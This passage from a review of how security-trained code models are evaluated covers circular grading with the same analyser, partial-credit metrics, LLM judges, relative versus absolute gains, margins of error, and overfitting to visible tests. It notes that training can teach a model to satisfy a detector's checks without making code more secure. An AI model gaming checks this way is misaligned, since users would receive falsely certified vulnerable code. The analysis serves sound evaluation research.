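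They also report no separate functional scores for these models, although they object to false alarms mainly because false alarms make code less functional. The 11.6-point lead of FALCON over REAL's analyser at 7B could come from more working programs, fewer vulnerabilities, or both. At least 77.3% of the best 7B model's programs must have worked, because that was its joint pass rate. REAL's 7B model had a functional pass rate of 75.6% in Yao and colleagues' original experiment on the same dataset. The best combination therefore doesn't seem to have gained security by breaking code, but this comparison doesn't cover the other five rewards.

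### Training and grading with the same detector

REAL's original evaluation is circular, because the same analyser supplied the security reward and graded the results. If the analyser misses a type of vulnerability, training can make that vulnerability more common, and the evaluation will miss it too. A perfect security score, like the one REAL's larger models achieved on database tasks, shows only that the model learned to pass the analyser's checks.

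False alarms can also exaggerate the improvement from training by lowering the baseline score. Suppose that 60% of an untrained model's programs are secure, but the analyser flags half of those and all the vulnerable ones, so the model scores 30%. If training only teaches the model to write its secure programs in a style that the analyser doesn't flag, the score doubles to 60% even though the code is no more secure.

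The independent tests in the FALCON experiment suggest how much this matters. Yao and colleagues reported joint pass rates of 60.4% for the 3B model and 61.6% for the 7B model. When Le and colleagues trained models with the same analyser and graded them with the dataset's tests, the rates were 38.75% and 57.13%. The drop is large at 3B but modest at 7B. Some of it may come from the training method, since the original experiment used PPO and the later one GRPO.

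Circular grading also makes it hard to interpret Yao and colleagues' comparison of two rewards, the analyser and security tests. On SecCodePLT+, the analyser accepted only 47.0% of the programs from the 7B model trained with security tests. Those tests may have missed vulnerabilities, or the analyser may have rejected secure code in an unfamiliar style. Grading both models with the security tests as well would have helped separate these explanations.

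Other projects have the same problem. In SecureCodeRL, Sijwali used Bandit both to calculate the security reward and to report how much of the code was clean. PromSec also relies on Bandit. When Dai and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral on their version of SecCodePLT+, the code became more secure according to Bandit but less secure according to Bearer. But with GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised the share of programs that Bearer accepted from 64.0% to 68.6%, while Bandit's figure barely changed.

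## Reporting choices that change the result

Even with an accurate security checker, evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same training method depending on which tasks they use, how they score programs that partly work, and how they express the change after training. Researchers disagree about several of these choices, mostly for practical reasons.

### Separate tasks or the same programs

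Early developers of secure code models largely had to measure security and functional correctness on different tasks, because most security datasets had no unit tests and adding them was hard. Dai and colleagues point out that CyberSecEval's reference solutions are only fragments of functions and SecurityEval has no reference solutions. SVEN's developers therefore measured functional correctness on HumanEval and ran CodeQL on a separate set of security tasks, as Tessa and colleagues describe.

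When evaluators test security and correctness on separate tasks, they can miss a loss of correctness in the programs a model writes for security-sensitive tasks, as happened with ProSec. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) lists SecurityEval, LLMSecEval, CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval as benchmarks that do not check whether the code works.

The choice can change which method looks best. Wendlinger and colleagues compared SafeCoder with their own method, SCS-Code, which adds a vector associated with secure code to the model's internal activations as it writes. These are their results for CodeLlama-7B on CodeGuard+:

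| Method | Functional | Security rate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68.1% | 69.2% | 42.1% |
| SafeCoder | 35.0% | 79.8% | 25.5% |
| SCS-Code | 65.7% | 72.0% | 48.2% |

SafeCoder has the lowest joint pass rate of the three, almost 17 points below the untreated model, but an evaluator who saw only the security rate would choose it.

### Programs left out of the score

The security rate in this table leaves out duplicates and programs that do not compile. *MACGen* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating code-writing agents, also counts security only among programs that compile, although its functional and joint scores cover all programs. This is defensible, since it means little to call a program that can't run safe or dangerous. But if a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 compile and 48 of those are secure, its security score is 80% among the programs that compile and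 48% among all of them.

The conditional security rate, the share of working programs that are secure, is undefined for tasks where a model writes no working program. An evaluator can skip these tasks or score them as zero, as *SEEK* (2026) does. Suppose one model solves 6 of 10 tasks, and 80% of its working programs for each solved task are secure. Another solves 9, and 60% are secure. The first model leads by 80% to 60% if the evaluator skips unsolved tasks, but trails by 48% to 54% if they count as zero.

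### Strict scoring or partial credit

Dai and colleagues designed SAFE to give partial credit because they think secure code that nearly works is useful to developers. In *Poster*, a short summary of their study, Dai, Xu and Tao give the example of code that is mostly correct but lacks a few lines for handling different data types.

A metric that gives partial credit can rise while the joint pass rate falls. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-4o on SecCodePLT+, the joint pass rate fell from 3.99% to 3.49%, but SAFE rose from 0.107 to 0.123. The average share of tests passed also fell, from 23.9% to 21.6%, so SAFE probably rose because the analysers accepted more of the programs that partly worked. With CodeLlama on the same dataset, CodeGuard+ has a higher joint pass rate than PromSec but a lower SAFE score.

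Liang and colleagues keep the joint pass rate as their main result because it reflects whether a program is ready to deploy. They report SAFE to check whether partial credit would change the conclusion. They point out that SAFE assumes partly working secure code is valuable to developers, but their study did not measure how much effort it takes to finish such code.

That effort may depend little on the share of tests passed. The version of `read_note` that rejects every slash and every second dot scores 0.23 under SAFE. The quickest way to make it pass the remaining tests is to delete the guard, which turns it into the open program. Its SAFE score would then have included credit for security that disappeared when the developer finished the code.

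Partial credit also requires several tests per task. Most of the tasks in Liang and colleagues' study have only one hidden functional test, so a program gets full functional credit or none, and SAFE often equals the joint pass rate.

### Unit tests or a language-model judge

Wu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade functionality on CyberSecEval, and cite studies in which strong models largely agreed with people about whether code was correct. They also used the same judge and prompt for every program, and argue that this keeps comparisons between methods reliable even if the grades are too high or too low.

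That argument works only if the judge's mistakes don't depend on how a program is written. Security training changes how a model writes code, for instance by adding checks and error handling, and a judge could mistake these for better functionality. Wu and colleagues checked 50 programs by hand and report that the judge was right in "the vast majority of cases", without giving a number. If it was right on 45 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 79% and 96%.

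Wu and colleagues also argue that the judge ranks the models on CyberSecEval much as unit tests rank them on CWEval. For CodeLlama and the smaller Qwen model, the two rankings of the untrained model, ProSec, SafeCoder and SecCoderX are identical. They differ in two places for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where the judge puts SecCoderX above the untrained model and SafeCoder above ProSec, and the unit tests reverse both. So the judge can probably detect large losses of functionality like ProSec's, but it is less clear that it can show whether SecCoderX gained or lost a few points.

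SecCoderX's average gain of 2.0 points in Effective Safety Rate (ESR) with CodeLlama comes entirely from CyberSecEval, the benchmark that uses the judge. ESR rose by 4.9 points on CyberSecEval and fell by 0.9 points on CWEval, which uses unit tests. The two benchmarks also have different tasks and security checkers, which could explain the difference. Grading the CWEval programs with the judge as well would show how closely it agrees with unit tests on the same code.

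Unit tests can be unfair too. Some programs failed DualGauge's tests only because their output had the wrong form, and a judge might have accepted them.

### Relative or absolute change

Wu and colleagues' abstract reports that SecCoderX improves ESR by "approximately 10%" over untrained models. This is a percentage of each model's starting score, and the gain in percentage points is much smaller:

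| Model | Untrained | SecCoderX | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.96% | 21.94% | 2.0 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.44% | 31.91% | 3.5 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.45% | 35.82% | 3.4 | 10.4% |

The "11%–16%" gain in safety that they report is also relative. In points, it is between 5.0 and 7.8.

Relative change shows a gain in proportion to the model's baseline score. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports changes this way and gives the formula, 100 × (new score / baseline score − 1), so readers can't mistake them for percentage points. But the size of a relative change depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same 3.4-point gain is a 10% increase in ESR or a 5% reduction in its shortfall from a perfect score. A low baseline can also make a small change look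 large. GPT-4o's score drops from 3.99% to 3.49% with PromSec, which is a relative loss of 12.5% but a difference of only six programs out of 1,201.

Readers also need to know which baseline a percentage refers to. In their list of contributions, Wu and colleagues put the improvement at approximately 10% "over prior methods" instead of over untrained models. But SecCoderX's average ESR is 28% to 74% (4.8 to 15.3 points) higher than the better of ProSec and SafeCoder on each model.

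### How much could be chance

On CWEval alone, SecCoderX raised the ESR of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 32.91% to 34.31%, a gain of 1.4 points on 119 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of security-sensitive programming, and each one simply succeeds or fails, the 95% margin of error for a score near 34% is

1.96 · √(0.34 · 0.66 / 119) ≈ 0.085

or about 8.5 points either way. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 119 tasks, the margin for the difference between them would be about 12 points.

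A model's benchmark score is exact as a claim about those 119 tasks, but not as evidence that a method makes models write better code in general, which is what papers usually want to claim.

The margin for the difference can be much smaller than 12 points because both models attempted the same tasks. A very hard task defeats both of them, and a very easy one defeats neither, so these tasks add nothing to the difference. An evaluator can compare the models task by task and count only the tasks where the results changed. If the trained model succeeds on b tasks that the untrained one failed, and fails on c tasks that it solved, the change over n tasks is (b − c)/n, with a margin of roughly

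1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

A net gain of two tasks on CWEval is 1.7 points. The 95% margin of error on that gain is 3.3 points if the model gained three tasks and lost one, but 10.1 points if it gained 20 and lost 18. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't calculate the margin unless the paper reports how many tasks changed.

Pairing cannot rescue a gain this small, though. Even if the trained model gained two tasks and lost none, two random changes would both go in the same direction half the time. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the model would have to gain at least six tasks and lose none, which is a gain of 5 points on CWEval. (ESR gives partial scores, so its 1.4 points could be made up of many small improvements. An evaluator would need the score on each task to test for that.)

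Running the evaluation again doesn't solve the problem either, because it shows only how much a score varies when the model repeats the same tasks. Wendlinger and colleagues give 95% intervals of about one point either way, calculated from ten runs on the same 91 tasks. Those intervals leave out the variation that would come from using different tasks, which could be as much as 10 points either way for a score near 48%. Variation between training runs is separate from both, and evaluators can measure it only by training the model several times.

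### Tests the model has seen

Evaluators must also decide whether to score a program with tests the model has already used. Liang and colleagues studied this in an August 2026 experiment called SecTDD, which covers prompting and repair but not training. They divided each task's tests into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour or attack. For `read_note`, the visible tests might attack with `..` and the hidden ones with a full path such as `/etc/passwd`. The model could see the visible tests or learn which ones it had failed. The hidden tests ran once, on the finished program.

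The experiment used 31 Python tasks from the security benchmarks CWEval, CodeGuard+ and SALLM. Five models made 2,705 attempts in nine combinations of model and benchmark. Putting all the visible tests in the prompt raised the joint pass rate on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points. The rate rose in seven combinations and fell in two. In one of those two, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on SALLM, more programs worked, but the share that were secure fell from 74.5% to 56.4%.

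Some programs passed every visible test and still failed a hidden one:

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of those, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 213 of 465 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description and visible tests | 389 of 465 | 73 (18.8%) |
| Description, then all failed tests | 360 of 465 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Description, then selected failed tests | 360 of 465 | 50 (13.9%) |

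Putting the visible tests in the prompt raised the pass rate on those tests from 46% to 84%, a gain of 38 points. The share of programs that passed both the visible and hidden tests rose by 25 points, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to the hidden tests.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 55 programs for CodeGuard+ with the visible tests in the prompt. All 55 passed those tests, but ten failed hidden ones. Liang and colleagues' discussion gives the number as five, but their joint pass rate of 81.8% implies ten. A repair loop could not help these programs because they had no visible test failures to fix.

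SecTDD can't show how large this gap would be after training. But the tests in a training reward play a similar role to the visible tests, and reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to adapt to them. Researchers who train models therefore have at least as much reason to keep some types of attack out of the reward and use them only for evaluation.

Evaluators can also exaggerate a gain through their choice of tasks. In an early pilot, Liang and colleagues found that feedback produced large gains on three CodeGuard+ tasks, which they had chosen because each had a failure to repair or an opportunity for feedback. On all 11 suitable tasks, selected failure messages led to successful repairs in only 4 of 110 attempts.

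The repair results also show why a joint score is not enough by itself. Across all three benchmarks, revising programs in response to selected failures made 80 more programs pass all the hidden tests, and no program that had already passed them all began to fail. But eight programs that had worked stopped working, which did not affect the joint pass rate because they had been vulnerable from the start.

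All 2,705 attempts come from the same 31 tasks, so they are not independent. Liang and colleagues therefore averaged the attempts at each task before testing for significance, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.125, so no comparison was significant at the 5% level. The average gain of 19.3 points is large, but it may not hold for other tasks.

### What a training paper should report

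At a minimum, a paper that trains a code model for security should report these numbers for security-sensitive tasks:

1. **The four states.** How many programs were F+S+, F+S−, F−S+ and F−S−, before and after training, with programs that do not compile listed separately. Readers can calculate the functional, security, joint and conditional rates from these counts, and express any change in points or as a percentage.
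2. **Tasks gained and lost.** How many tasks the trained model newly solved securely and how many it no longer did, out of how many in total. If the evaluators sampled several programs per task, they should give the success rate on each task instead.
3. **Partial success.** The average share of unit tests that the secure programs passed, so that readers who value unfinished code can take it into account.
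4. **Variation between training runs.** The joint pass rate for each random seed.
5. **Held-out results.** The four counts again, from functional tests and a security checker that played no part in training.
6. **The judge's error rate.** If a language model graded functionality, how often it disagreed with people or unit tests, given separately for programs from the untrained and trained models.

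*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) already uses the joint pass rate as its main metric and also reports the functional, conditional and raw security rates. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend that benchmarks also report whether a program uses the intended defence, because some programs appear to follow the right security principle but are still open to attack. Their method requires another judge to assess this, and that judge would be a further source of error.

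Publishing the result for each task would cover most of the list and make mistakes easier to find. Wendlinger and colleagues give SCS-Code's joint pass rate on Mistral as 48.7% in one table and 42.17% in another. The second table's figures for Mistral nearly match those for untreated CodeLlama, so someone probably copied the wrong row. At 42.17%, SCS-Code trails SafeCoder by almost 7 points, but at 48.7% the two are practically tied.
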